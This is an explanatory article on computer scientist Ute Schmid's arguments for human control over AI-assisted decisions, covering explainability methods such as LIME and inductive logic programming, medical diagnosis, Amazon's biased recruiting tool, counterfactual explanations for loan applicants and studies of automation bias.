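# Ute Schmid on human oversight of AI decisions and responsibility for them

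## Who Ute Schmid is and what she argues

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person can check, correct or overrule an AI system's output. Hospitals, banks and employers use AI systems to prepare decisions, and the European Union's AI Act requires oversight for the uses it classes as high-risk. Ute Schmid, a German computer scientist who also trained as a psychologist, argues that a person must make the final decision when it is serious, and that this person needs to see what the system's output is based on. She calls the rule that a person makes the final decision *menschliche Kontrolle* (human control).

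Schmid holds diplomas in psychology and computer science from the Technical University of Berlin, where she took her doctorate in 1994. She became a professor at Bamberg in 2004 and heads the chair of cognitive systems there, according to the University of Bamberg's *Prof. Dr. Ute Schmid*. Since 2020 she has sat on the board of directors of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), and she is a member of the Bavarian AI Council. From 2020 to 2025 she led a project group on "Comprehensible AI" at Fraunhofer IIS, an applied research institute, according to KI-Campus' *Prof. Dr Ute Schmid*. Much of her research is on methods that make a model's output understandable and let people correct the model, and she recommends such methods to the public as a remedy. She recognises their limits, probably helped by her training in psychology. In bidt's *The AI Scout*, a portrait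 from early 2021, she said it would be a mistake to think that any explanation at all will make people understand a system better.

### From fallible models to a human decision

The fullest recent version of the argument is a chapter in a German collection on AI. Schmid (2025), in *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence"), starts from a difference between AI and ordinary software. A programmer can, at least in theory, guarantee that an ordinary program gives the right output for every input, though few large programs come with such a proof. With AI systems, this guarantee isn't possible even in theory.

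The reason lies in the kinds of problem people use AI for. Some have too many possible solutions to search through, as in chess or route planning. Programs for these use heuristics, rules of thumb about which paths look promising, and so may miss the best solution or find none. Other problems require a lot of expert knowledge and common sense, and developers build knowledge-based systems for them. Schmid's argument rests mostly on a third kind, where nobody can write down the rules. People recognise a cat in a photograph, and a dermatologist recognises a suspicious mole, but neither can list every feature that identifies it. Developers therefore collect examples, usually labelled with the right answer by people, and a learning algorithm generalises from them. The resulting model is usually a "black box", meaning that people cannot read from it how it turns an input into an output.

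Developers can still measure how well such a model does. They hold back part of the labelled data, run the finished model on it and count the errors. Two figures are standard. For a given class, say "tumour", precision is the share of the inputs assigned to the class that really belong to it. Sensitivity is the share of the inputs belonging to the class that the model finds. With *TP* for true positives, *FP* for false positives and *FN* for false negatives:

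- precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)
- sensitivity = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

These are averages over a test set, so a user cannot tell from them whether the output on the screen is one of the errors.

The averages can also mislead, because a model that relies on an irrelevant regularity in the training data will score well if the test data contain it too. Researchers call this a Clever Hans model, after a horse that early twentieth-century audiences believed could do sums but that was reacting to small movements of its owner. In an explainer published by bidt, Schmid gives the example of a system that has learned from its training pictures that where there is a meadow, there is a horse. It gives the right answer for the wrong reason, and fails when shown an empty meadow. Models can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of input. In the 2025 chapter, Schmid imagines a model trained only on animals that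 labels a picture of a refrigerator "polar bear" because it is white, whereas a person would notice that this was something new.

So a learned model will sometimes be wrong, often with no sign of it in the output, and someone has to be able to catch and correct the error. Schmid argues that to do this, the person must be able to trace which information led the system to its output. She calls transparency "eine wesentliche Voraussetzung" (an essential precondition) for human oversight. She concludes that a human must always make the final decision, whether about a diagnosis or a loan. She concedes that people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and that explanations can misrepresent the model. Both problems affect whether the rule works in practice.

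The argument has a gap even before those problems come up. People make mistakes too, so the fact that models make them does not show that people should have the last word. Schmid notes that models now outperform most people at recognising skin cancer, and cites a study in which one model beat 136 of 157 dermatologists at classifying images of skin lesions. If only accuracy counted, one could conclude instead that the better performer should decide.

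Schmid gives several further reasons for human control. She thinks that human generalisation is more robust and flexible than machine learning in everyday matters, and that people's experience of the physical world complements a model's ability to find patterns in large amounts of data. She also says that many sensitive areas have no correct answer, since what counts as fair depends on the culture, the company or the institution. In the 2021 portrait, bidt quotes her as saying that once people drop out of the application, they lose competence as well as control. The claim about generalisation is empirical, and better models could weaken it. The claim about fairness would hold even with a perfect classifier, because a bank cannot use a test set to decide which of two fair-seeming lending rules it ought to adopt. It is therefore the stronger argument for human control, at least in decisions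 about people.

### Trustworthiness, trust and calibration

People who make decisions with a machine's help need to know how far to rely on it. Schmid distinguishes a system's trustworthiness from people's trust in it, which are confused in everyday speech. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and includes how accurate it is, how well it handles unusual inputs and whether it treats groups fairly, while trust is something a person ascribes to the system. People may trust a poor system because it looks objective, or ignore a good one because they dislike computers.

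Schmid argues that trust should be based on trustworthiness, and she calls a good fit between the two calibrated trust. It applies to a particular output in a particular task, whereas many questionnaires measure a general attitude to AI. Suppose a system is right in 95 cases out of 100. A user who accepts all 100 outputs trusts the system about as much as its record warrants, but still goes wrong five times. A user who rejects them all loses 95 correct answers. Someone with calibrated trust would accept most of the outputs and closely check a small group that includes the five wrong ones. To do that, the user needs information about the individual case, which explanations are supposed to provide.

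In *How much trust does generative AI deserve?*, a 2025 bidt interview, Schmid describes calibrating trust as judging, for each task one hands over, how much work to put into checking the result. She also distinguishes between trusting the underlying method, the provider, the developers' skill, the training data, the specific tool and the individual output. Good grounds for trusting one of these may not be good grounds for trusting another. For example, a reputable provider can sell a tool that fails on an unusual case. She finds the sentence "I trust the AI" inappropriate because one can trust one's mother's advice, but with a machine the question is whether it works.

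All this requires a lot of the user. In a public lecture covered in bidt's *Ute Schmid at vhs.wissen live*, she said that without expertise in the field and a basic understanding of AI it is "virtually impossible" to judge the quality of an output. If she is right, human control is harder to achieve than the rule alone suggests. An organisation can give a person a veto at the end of the process, but someone who lacks the knowledge to use it doesn't really control the final decision.

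### The seven requirements of 2019

Schmid bases her account of trustworthiness on seven requirements from guidelines published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission appointed. In her chapter, she assigns each requirement to the fields she thinks are responsible for it and to any AI methods that help meet it.

| Requirement | Responsible field | AI methods |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | AI, human-computer interaction | Explainability, interactivity |
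| Technical robustness and safety | AI, software engineering | Performance evaluation, hybrid AI (learning combined with coded knowledge) |
| Privacy and data quality | Computer science, law | None listed |
| Transparency | AI, cognitive science | Explainability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | AI | Avoiding and reducing bias |
| Social and environmental well-being | Socio-technical embedding | None listed |
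| Accountability | Law | None listed |

Schmid considers four of the seven solvable by technical means, at least in large part: robustness, non-discrimination, transparency, and human control and oversight. For human control, she has in mind interfaces that can present an output together with its grounds and accept a correction, and methods that use such corrections to improve the model. Technical means cannot fully secure human control, because the employer decides whether employees have the time to think before overruling the system and the standing to do so often.

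Schmid leaves only accountability to law alone. She divides privacy between computer scientists and lawyers, and in her scheme social and environmental well-being depends on how a system fits into its surroundings. She looks mainly to regulation for the non-technical side in general. For her argument about responsibility, this division means that human control determines who makes a decision but not who is liable when it turns out badly. A doctor or loan officer who followed a faulty recommendation might reasonably want to share the blame with whoever built or bought the system.

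### The bridge

Schmid also makes this argument in an interview, bidt's *I would never walk across a bridge that an AI system built*. Asked whether a machine should ever take responsibility, she answers that machines help to master complexity but that responsibility ultimately lies with the human being. She would never cross a bridge "calculated and built exclusively by AI", because there must still be experts who can check the calculations. The interview is undated, but its first question is about DALL-E 2, an image generator that was not yet open to the public when the student newspaper ruprecht described it in June 2022 in *Kunst oder künstlich*, so the interview is from 2022 or later.

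The picture is a good one, but it supports only part of her case. An engineer can check whether a bridge will stand by recalculating the loads from the drawings and the properties of the steel, without knowing how the AI system came up with the design. Here a person can exercise control over a complete black box, so Schmid goes too far in the chapter when she writes that people can judge an output *only* if they can trace the information behind it. Transparency becomes essential where no independent check is available in time. For example, a bank can find out whether an applicant will repay only by lending the money and waiting.

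The bridge example shows that control depends on people keeping their skills. In the same interview, Schmid warns that as AI spreads, people must extend their competences without unlearning the old ones. The announcement of her October 2026 lecture (bidt, *vhs.wissen live*) includes a similar warning that people who delegate too much thinking to AI may lose essential abilities or never acquire them. If so, human control can undermine itself, because the more often the machine is right, the less practice its overseers get and the less prepared they are when it is wrong. The bridge example is no longer very hypothetical, since AI already speeds up the structural models that engineers use. *KI in der Tragwerksplanung* (2026), in the engineering weekly VDI nachrichten, discusses who checks the assumptions and who is liable if the authorities do not recalculate.

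### How far the rule extends

Schmid's position on fully automated AI has varied. According to the 2021 portrait by bidt, she opposes it "in any field", though the phrase is the institute's and may be blunter than what she said. In the 2025 chapter, she accepts that developers are building fully autonomous systems in some areas, such as driving. She expects people to keep making the final decision in the great majority of fields. This is partly a forecast and partly a demand, and she does not clearly separate the two. In the interview with bidt from the same year, she puts her position most simply, saying that human control is essential whenever something is really important.

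Driving fits that formula badly, because a car's decision whether to brake can kill someone. Schmid does not explain the exception, but a likely reason is that nobody can read an explanation and veto a decision in the half-second before a collision. People can only control such a system earlier, when they design it, test it and decide which roads it may run on. She describes something close to this in the bridge interview with bidt, when she says that in aviation many people share the responsibility, from the developer and the quality inspector to the pilot and the air traffic controllers. On that model a person is still responsible for what the machine does, but a person need not control each decision. Human control in her strict sense is meant for slower cases, in which a doctor or a loan officer has time to look at the output and disagree.

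## Medical diagnosis and the need for explanations

In July 2021, Babic, Gerke and colleagues warned in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, published in Science, that many explanations of medical AI mislead the people who use them. This started a dispute over whether explanations help doctors tell a diagnostic system's good outputs from its bad ones. Schmid replied within days, and her reply is the clearest statement of what she thinks an explanation has to do.

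### The dispute of July 2021

The Science article distinguishes between interpretable models and post hoc explanations, which people often conflate. An interpretable model is one whose learned rules people can read, such as a decision tree. A post hoc explanation is produced afterwards for a black box, typically by a second algorithm that looks for a simple function whose outputs resemble the black box's. This algorithm learns from the black box's outputs, not from the original patient data, and the match is never perfect, since otherwise the function and the black box would be the same. So the explanation the doctor reads describes the simpler function, while the black box still makes the predictions. Babic and colleagues call what the doctor gains from this "ersatz understanding".

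They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation for almost the same image. They would rather regulators assess how a device performs when its intended users operate it, with clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. Doctors already prescribe drugs on this basis. Many know little about the trials behind an approved drug and rely on other experts having examined it. The article makes an exception for decisions about scarce resources. If a hospital were to use predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one of a few dialysis machines, the article favors an interpretable model from the start, even a less accurate one.

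In her statement for Science Media Center's *Explainable AI in der Medizin*, a collection of expert comments, Schmid conceded that the arguments against post hoc explanations were plausible. Such explanations could create unjustified trust and tempt people to approve a system's decisions without scrutiny, and some methods don't guarantee that the explanation matches what the system did. She wrote that post hoc explanations were "nicht unbedingt sinnvoll" (not necessarily useful). Meißner (2021), in *Der Nutzen der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, a report for the medical newspaper Ärzte Zeitung, dropped the "necessarily", which made Schmid sound more hostile to them than she was.

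Schmid disagreed with the article about the remedy. The article treats interpretable models as an alternative to explanations, but she wants both, because even a readable model becomes hard to follow once it is complex enough. She also wants doctors to be able to correct the explanations. The theologian Peter Dabrock, a former chair of the German Ethics Council, was much harsher in the same collection, calling the article's sharp opposition between interpretable models and explanations a straw man.

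Schmid makes transparency a precondition of human oversight, so accepting that a common way of providing it can fail is a serious concession. Her position then depends largely on how that approach fails and whether her own methods do better.

### How LIME explains an image

One of the best-known early methods is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). It finds out which parts of an input matter by deleting some of them and watching what happens to the output. For an image it works like this:

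1. It groups neighbouring pixels that look alike into patches, called superpixels.
2. It makes many copies of the image and paints over a random selection of patches in each, in grey or in the patch's average colour.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score for the class in question, say "tumour".
4. It fits a linear model to these scores, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original.

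With *d* patches, the linear model has the form

*f*(*z*) ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₔ*z*ₔ

where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's score for a copy, and *z*ᵢ is 1 if patch *i* is intact and 0 if LIME has painted over it. The weight *w*ᵢ estimates how much patch *i* adds to the score. Suppose the tumour score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 whenever patch 7 is missing and hardly moves otherwise. Patch 7 then gets a weight of about 0.6, and LIME highlights it for the doctor.

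LIME doesn't use the classifier's internal workings, so people can apply it to any model. But it can only highlight whole patches, and a separate algorithm forms these without using any information about the classifier or medicine. Schmid and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold et al., 2019). They trained a neural network to recognise malaria in images of blood cells, and it was right on 96.4 per cent of the test images. For 85 infected cells that the network had classified correctly, they used LIME to find the most important patch, trying several ways of forming patches, and compared it with the area that people had marked by hand as relevant. They measured the match with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together, so 1 means a perfect match.

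| Method of forming patches | Average overlap with the human marking |
|---|---|
| Quick-Shift, LIME's default | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quick-Shift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

Although the network and the cells were the same throughout, a doctor would have seen quite different explanations of the same diagnosis, depending on a setting unrelated to how the network reached it.

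The figures don't show that Compact-Watershed gives the true explanation, because they measure agreement with the human markings rather than faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually did. The team had also tuned every method except the default to agree with those markings as closely as possible. If a network relied on a stain at the edge of the slide, a faithful explanation would agree badly with the human marking. Schallner and colleagues warn that the ranking may not hold for other kinds of image.

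Other researchers have found the same weakness. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which lets users draw the patches themselves, calls LIME unsafe for many medical images because the patches ignore what the image shows. It also reports that noise can change which areas LIME marks. Researchers are still studying the problem, for instance in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026). In her 2025 chapter, Schmid cites the malaria result as evidence that explanations are not always faithful, and writes that researchers who present a new method now have to test whether its explanations are faithful.

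### Rules that a doctor can read

Schmid's alternative is inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that produces rules in logic. An ILP program takes examples that belong to a class, examples that don't, and background knowledge from experts. It then searches for a rule that covers the examples in the class and excludes the others.

Her example is tumour tissue that has invaded another kind of tissue. *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support* (Bruckert et al., 2020), one of the sources she gave for her statement, uses the tumour class pT3, which pathologists assign to tumours that have grown deep into their surroundings. In a simplified version, the program might first try the rule "the sample contains a tumour". This covers every pT3 sample but also the earlier stages, so the program adds conditions until the rule excludes them. It might end up with the rule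 "a sample is pT3 if it contains a tumour and fat tissue, and the tumour touches the fat tissue". The experts define "touches" beforehand as part of the background knowledge, and the program learns that it matters for this class. A simple decision tree that works from a list of measurements, such as tumour size, cannot easily express this condition, because it concerns the position of two regions relative to each other. That is why Schmid calls ILP more expressive than the interpretable models discussed in *Science*.

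The program reaches its answer by applying the rule, so the rule accurately describes that step. The program can also list the steps for a particular patient in ordinary sentences, and the doctor can ask about each one.

ILP only works on symbolic data, and a scan consists of pixels. Schmid therefore has a neural network first recognise the kinds of tissue, and ILP then learn rules about them. The first step is still a black box. The rule about touching fat tissue may be sound, but the network may have mistaken something else for fat. In pathology this is less serious, since a trained doctor can look at the region and see whether it is fat. It is more serious where a model's advantage comes from patterns that nobody has a word for, because then the experts have no concepts to supply. Babic and colleagues expect demands for explanation to reduce accuracy most in such areas, including image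 recognition and genetic analysis. ILP looks most promising where medicine already has good concepts and the difficulty is in combining them.

### What each kind of explanation tells a doctor

Suppose a system has classified a tissue sample as pT3 and the doctor has to decide whether to accept this. A heatmap, which LIME and similar methods produce, colours the tumour. She now knows that the system was probably responding to the tumour and not to a label in the corner of the slide. But she had most likely seen the tumour already, and she needs to know how serious it is. As Schmid points out in the chapter, that depends on its size and its relation to the surrounding tissue, which the heatmap does not show.

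A verbal rule addresses this. If the system's output comes with the sentence "the tumour touches fat tissue", the doctor can examine that border and disagree. Schmid would show both the coloured region, to mark where the tumour is, and the sentence, to explain why it belongs to this class.

Schmid recommends examples for features that are hard to put into words, such as an irregular shape. A prototype is a typical case of the class, like the picture of a disease in a medical textbook. A near miss is a case that closely resembles the patient's but that the model puts in a different class. In the tumour case, it might be a sample in which a thin strip of muscle still separates the tumour from the fat. By comparing it with the patient's sample, the doctor learns which differences change the model's classification. If the only visible difference were a darker stain, she would have good reason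 to distrust the output. Examples can also mislead, because two samples differ in many ways at once and the doctor may attribute the classification to the wrong difference.

In her later work, Schmid matches explanations to their users. Heatmaps suit developers looking for faults in a model, while doctors and other experts need concepts and examples that help them judge a single output. For people affected by a decision, such as rejected loan applicants, she prefers counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different decision.

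Samek and Schmid (2025) extend this to seven invented users in *Nachvollziehbare KI* ("Comprehensible AI"), a white paper written with other experts for the German AI network Plattform Lernende Systeme. One of them, Kofi, is a specialist at a university hospital who knows medicine well but very little about AI. He has little time, so he needs explanations that he can take in quickly and that still let him question the output. These needs are hard to meet together, because an explanation short enough for a busy ward leaves things out, and Kofi cannot know whether they were important.

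The white paper also concedes that people can often do without an explanation. The owner of a guide dog, for example, doesn't know how it recognises a clear crossing but trusts that the trainers have prepared it well. This concession is in some tension with Schmid's claim that transparency is essential to oversight, and it resembles what Babic and colleagues say about drugs.

### Correcting the explanation

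In 2020 Schmid and her Bamberg colleague Bettina Finzel proposed "mutual explanations", in which the doctor gives explanations as well as receiving them. Their example was the classification of tumour tissue. The doctor can correct the system's explanation as well as its diagnosis, and the developers use the corrections to improve the model.

The white paper describes such a process from later work that Schmid co-wrote. The system picks the case it can learn most from and presents its output with an explanation. If the output is wrong, the expert corrects it. If the output is right, she checks the explanation and corrects any errors in it. The system adds the corrected case to its data and learns again.

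Ordinary feedback leaves out the second check. If a model correctly outputs "pT3" but gives the dark stain as its reason, a doctor who can only mark diagnoses as right or wrong would mark this one as right and so reinforce the mistake. By rejecting the reason, she can catch the fault before it produces a wrong diagnosis. The method is also practical for doctors. Bruckert and colleagues note that experts find it easier to say why a particular case belongs to a class than to describe the class in full.

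Letting doctors correct a model through its explanations has a weakness that goes back to LIME. If an explanation is unfaithful, the doctor may correct a fault that the model doesn't have and make the model worse. Samek and Schmid list this as an open problem, along with careless corrections and the time that correcting takes. They report that the approach has improved cancer-detection models in studies close to practice, but that researchers don't yet know enough about how it affects users' trust.

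### When the system is more accurate than the doctor

In the 2021 collection, the medical ethicist Robert Ranisch pointed out that a doctor's reasoning can be as much of a black box to a patient as the machine's. If in doubt, he thought, the patient would surely prefer a more reliable diagnosis to a better explanation. He still wanted some transparency, because doctors otherwise cannot inform their patients properly. A 2023 article by S. Kawamleh, included in the German bioethics centre DRZE's reading list *Interpretierbarkeit und Erklärbarkeit*, goes further and opposes explainability requirements in health care outright.

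The objection is strong against Schmid because she accepts its main premise for skin cancer. She answers that people cope better with unfamiliar inputs and bring experience a model lacks. This answer is weaker here than elsewhere, since she makes the first claim chiefly for everyday matters and judging moles is a narrow specialist task. It is more convincing for unusual cases within that task, such as a rare disease missing from the training data. Ranisch suggests that a system should indicate how reliable it is in each case, which would help doctors find doubtful outputs without an explanation. Doctors would still miss some, since a model can also assign high confidence to a wrong output when the input is unlike anything in its training data. Ranisch also notes, in Schmid's favour, that most of the studies in which AI beat the experts took place under ideal conditions, often with old data.

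Some arithmetic shows what a doctor's veto has to achieve. Let *a* be the share of cases the system gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *o* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrules. Together they are right in a share of cases equal to

*a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

If a system is right in 950 out of 1,000 cases and a doctor corrects 40 per cent of its 50 errors, she saves 20 patients from a wrong diagnosis. But if she also overrules more than 20 of the 950 correct outputs, about 2 per cent, the patients would have been better off without her. With a system that is right in 990 cases, the same doctor corrects four errors, and overruling more than four correct outputs would outweigh that benefit. The veto therefore becomes harder to justify by accuracy alone as the system improves.

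Explanations help if they raise *c* by more than enough to offset any rise in *o*. Ersatz understanding would instead make a doctor accept errors she might otherwise have caught. To find out which happens, researchers would have to give some doctors only the output and others the output with an explanation, then count separately what they do when the system is right and when it is wrong. Neither side offered such figures in 2021. Schmid cited projects in Bamberg and at Fraunhofer as showing that explanations can usefully accompany interpretable models, but her statement includes no measurements of doctors' decisions. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi holds that advice which seems transparent can make people overconfident, and that explanations are better used to audit models for flaws and bias.

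Auditing may well be the safer use of explanations. Wojciech Samek, the white paper's lead author, says in BIFOLD's *New Whitepaper on XAI* that the latest methods can test whether a skin cancer model follows the ABCDE rule, a checklist doctors use for suspicious moles. Specialists can do this without time pressure, before any patient is involved. But such a test doesn't help the doctor judge an individual output, which is where Schmid wants her to have control.

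The accuracy objection is also much stronger for diagnosis than for treatment, because diagnosis deals with questions of fact, such as whether a tumour has reached the fat tissue. Whether an 85-year-old should have an operation depends partly on what she wants from the time she has left, and a system's accuracy on past scans doesn't settle that.

### Who answers for a mistake

Ranisch and Dabrock also disagreed about responsibility. Ranisch observed that people like to blame a particular person, if necessary whoever stands closest to the machine. But as more people and machines are involved in a diagnosis, any of them can cause an error. He thought we may have to get used to a kind of shared responsibility, even if it is unsatisfying. Dabrock insisted that the patient must be able to find out who is responsible and liable, and that someone must promptly explain the decision to her. Whatever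 the algorithm decided, "ein Mensch muss die Entscheidung rechtfertigen können" (a human being must be able to justify the decision). Where that is impossible, he said, AI systems fail and deserve no trust.

Ranisch and Dabrock disagree less than they seem to, because Ranisch is mainly asking where errors come from and Dabrock is mainly asking what the patient is owed. A hospital could name one doctor who has to justify the diagnosis and still share the cost of an error with the manufacturer.

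Dabrock's demand doesn't settle the argument about explanations either. A doctor who doesn't know how the model works inside might still justify a diagnosis by saying that the system did well in trials with similar patients and that she found nothing in the scan to contradict it. She justifies prescribing an approved drug in much the same way. Babic and colleagues warn that post hoc explanations can even confuse an investigation after an error, because they only approximate the function behind the decision.

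The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer) states in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin* (2025) that responsibility for diagnosis and treatment always lies with doctors, who may not hand it over to an AI system. But it also says that individual doctors must not bear the whole burden of introducing and using these systems, and it assigns a central role to manufacturers and to the institutions that run hospitals.

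Doctors must check whether an AI recommendation is plausible, and the association wants their training to preserve the knowledge they need for this. It accepts that the process behind a recommendation may not be fully transparent. It cites the German rules on lung cancer screening as an example of how to keep the decision with the doctor. Under these rules, the doctor reads the CT scan first without the detection software and then with it. She can therefore check the software's result against her own independent finding, even if the software provides no explanation.

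The Bundesärztekammer is more cautious about liability. Doctors risk liability if they use an uncertified device, operate it wrongly or fail to weigh its benefits against its dangers. Manufacturers may be liable for a design fault or faulty instructions. But a certified system that works as designed will still be wrong about some patients, and a careful doctor will sometimes find the wrong answer plausible. It isn't obvious that the patient could then hold either the doctor or the manufacturer liable.

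## Hiring, lending and other decisions about people

Doctors can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, but employers and banks usually can't check their decisions this way because they never see how the applicants they turned away would have done. They also have to decide what is fair, and Schmid gives this as a reason for keeping a person in charge.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

In her 2025 chapter, Schmid writes that Amazon used a system in 2015 to pick out suitable job applications, and that it systematically passed over women who applied for software engineering jobs. She blames sampling bias, since the training data contained hardly any female software developers. She adds that methods for dealing with underrepresented groups had existed for years and that Amazon ignored them.

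The original Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), supports most of the diagnosis. According to Dastin, Amazon's developers trained their models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. But the tool was experimental, and it lowered women's scores rather than shutting them out. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates", but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin doesn't report whether the team tried the remedies Schmid has in mind.

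One of these is reweighting, for which she cites Kamiran and Calders (2012). Suppose a company has 1,000 old applications. It hired 270 of the 900 men and 10 of the 100 women, or 28 per cent of all applicants. If gender had made no difference, it would have hired about 28 women. The developers count each hired woman 28/10 = 2.8 times and each rejected woman 72/90 = 0.8 times, and adjust the men's weights in the same way. Men and women succeed equally often in the weighted data, so a model trained on them is less likely to mark applicants down for signs that they are women.

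Deleting the gender field does much less. Schmid points out that other features that correlate with gender, such as height and weight, can make a model unfair in the same way. Résumés contain many such clues. Amazon's team made its models neutral towards the particular terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models might still sort people in other discriminatory ways. The models also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". If past decisions favoured men, a model that imitates those decisions becomes more accurate by using anything that helps predict an applicant's gender. Without the gender field, developers also can't calculate the weights or count how many women the model rejects.

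### Who judges what is fair

Reweighting rests on a judgement that the company should have hired men and women at the same rate. Someone who thought that one group had more relevant experience might disagree, and no algorithm can settle the disagreement. Because fairness depends on context, Schmid wants the people who make decisions to see what an output is based on, whether it concerns a loan or a medical treatment. She does not appear to have commented publicly on courts or judges.

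Schmid explains why people must set the standard of fairness, but the person handling a single case may not be able to tell whether a system meets it. A recruiter who learned that the word "executed" had raised an applicant's score would probably see nothing wrong. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares the scores of hundreds of men and women. Amazon's machine-learning specialists found the problem, although recruiters had been looking at the recommendations. Human control over fairness therefore has to start well before the final decision, and elsewhere in the chapter Schmid does give developers the task of using explanations to find unfair bias.

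### What a rejected borrower learns

For rejected applicants, Schmid prefers counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. In her example, a bank tells an applicant that it would have granted the loan if the sum had been 10,000 euros lower. Telling the applicant that she would have got the loan if she were ten years younger would be much less helpful, so Schmid excludes features that applicants cannot change.

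An invented scoring rule shows what this exclusion does. Let *i* be monthly income in thousands of euros, *l* the loan in thousands of euros and *a* the applicant's age. The bank calculates

*s* = 60 + 10*i* − *l* − *a*

and grants the loan if *s* is at least 0. A 50-year-old who earns 3,000 euros a month and asks for 50,000 gets 60 + 30 − 50 − 50 = −10, so the bank refuses. She would reach 0 by borrowing 10,000 euros less, by earning 1,000 euros more a month or by being ten years younger. All three statements are equally true of the model. Which change is the "smallest" depends on how many euros the designers treat as equal to a year of age.

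The first statement gives the applicant something she can do, without the bank having to reveal its formula. But if she suspects that the bank discriminates against older people, she needs the statement about her age. An explanation that helps her get a loan can hide her grounds for a complaint. She also has to know that a system was involved, which Schmid counts as part of transparency. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told Dastin that job candidates might never find out.

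The bank official who makes the decision needs a different explanation. He can learn from the sentence about 10,000 euros where the model's cutoff is, but not whether the cutoff is right, whether the income figure is out of date, or whether the applicant has savings that the model ignores. He should also see the effect of her age, since he is supposed to judge whether the refusal is fair. A bank that followed Schmid's advice for applicants would need a separate, unfiltered explanation for its staff.

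### How often people overrule biased advice

Even a good explanation is of little use to someone who doesn't question the output. Schmid calls this problem automation bias and says it can arise because people trust a seemingly objective system more than their own assessment, or because they lack the time to question it.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, measured how strong the effect can be in hiring. They gave 528 people in the United States short job descriptions and sets of five résumés, with four minutes per set to choose three candidates to interview. In each set, two white candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate clearly wasn't qualified. Participants first chose without advice and then saw recommendations that the researchers had made neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Since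 they had to pick three people, they nearly always favoured one group. The results for well-paid jobs were as follows.

| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Likelihood that participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
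| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without advice, people treated the groups alike. With moderately biased advice, they reproduced the bias almost exactly, and they resisted severely biased advice only a little. Distrusting the advice didn't reliably protect them from its bias. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6 per cent less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the advice was severely biased against those candidates. Hiring experience made no clear difference.

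The participants were not recruiters filling real jobs. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the senior author, Aylin Caliskan, said real hiring data are almost impossible to get. The team also gave participants no explanations for the AI's advice, so the experiment doesn't directly test Schmid's proposal, but it does show why a veto is a weak defence against discrimination. The four candidates were equally good, so nearly any choice of three was defensible, and a participant who followed the advice had no obvious mistake to correct.

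Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could find out why an AI system had flagged one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender played a part. They often chose not to look, especially when their bonuses depended on repayment, so better explanations won't help much if the people who should read them avoid doing so.

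### Deciding before the machine does

Schmid's main remedy is to have the system work in the background while the person decides, and show its output only if the two disagree. The person thus forms a view without seeing the machine's answer, like the radiologist who first reads a lung scan without the software. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also suggest letting people form their own judgment first. They note that forcing people to think about a case for a while seems to reduce the machine's influence on them, though people like such systems less.

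The remedy works best when the person and the model make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong in 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only about 10 cases. They will disagree in 180, and in half of those the person is wrong and can reconsider. But a hiring model trained on the decisions of the company's own recruiters may reproduce their prejudices. If 80 of the mistakes overlap, the person and the model disagree in only 40 cases, and the system gives no warning about 80 wrong decisions. Their agreement on those decisions would look like confirmation, even though it came from a shared prejudice.

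It also takes time. One of Dastin's sources said that people at Amazon wanted an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the top five. Under Schmid's arrangement, a recruiter would have to read all 100 first. And when the system's decision differs from the person's, the person may give in. Experts who discussed oversight at a seminar in 2025 worried about cases where going along with the AI is much easier than justifying dissent, according to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Lässt sich KI beaufsichtigen?* (2025) ("Can AI be supervised?"). An employer could reduce that pressure by asking people for reasons when they change a decision to match the machine's, as well as when they refuse to.

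### Equal partners and the last word

Schmid's other remedy is what she calls partnership systems. These present information in a form that suits both the person and the machine, and learn from the person's corrections, as in her work on tumour tissue. She expects people who can correct a system to value their own competence more. In medicine, a later test can show whether a correction was right, but there may be no such test for a recruiter's correction. A recruiter who keeps moving men up the list would teach the model to do the same, so someone would have to check the corrections for bias too.

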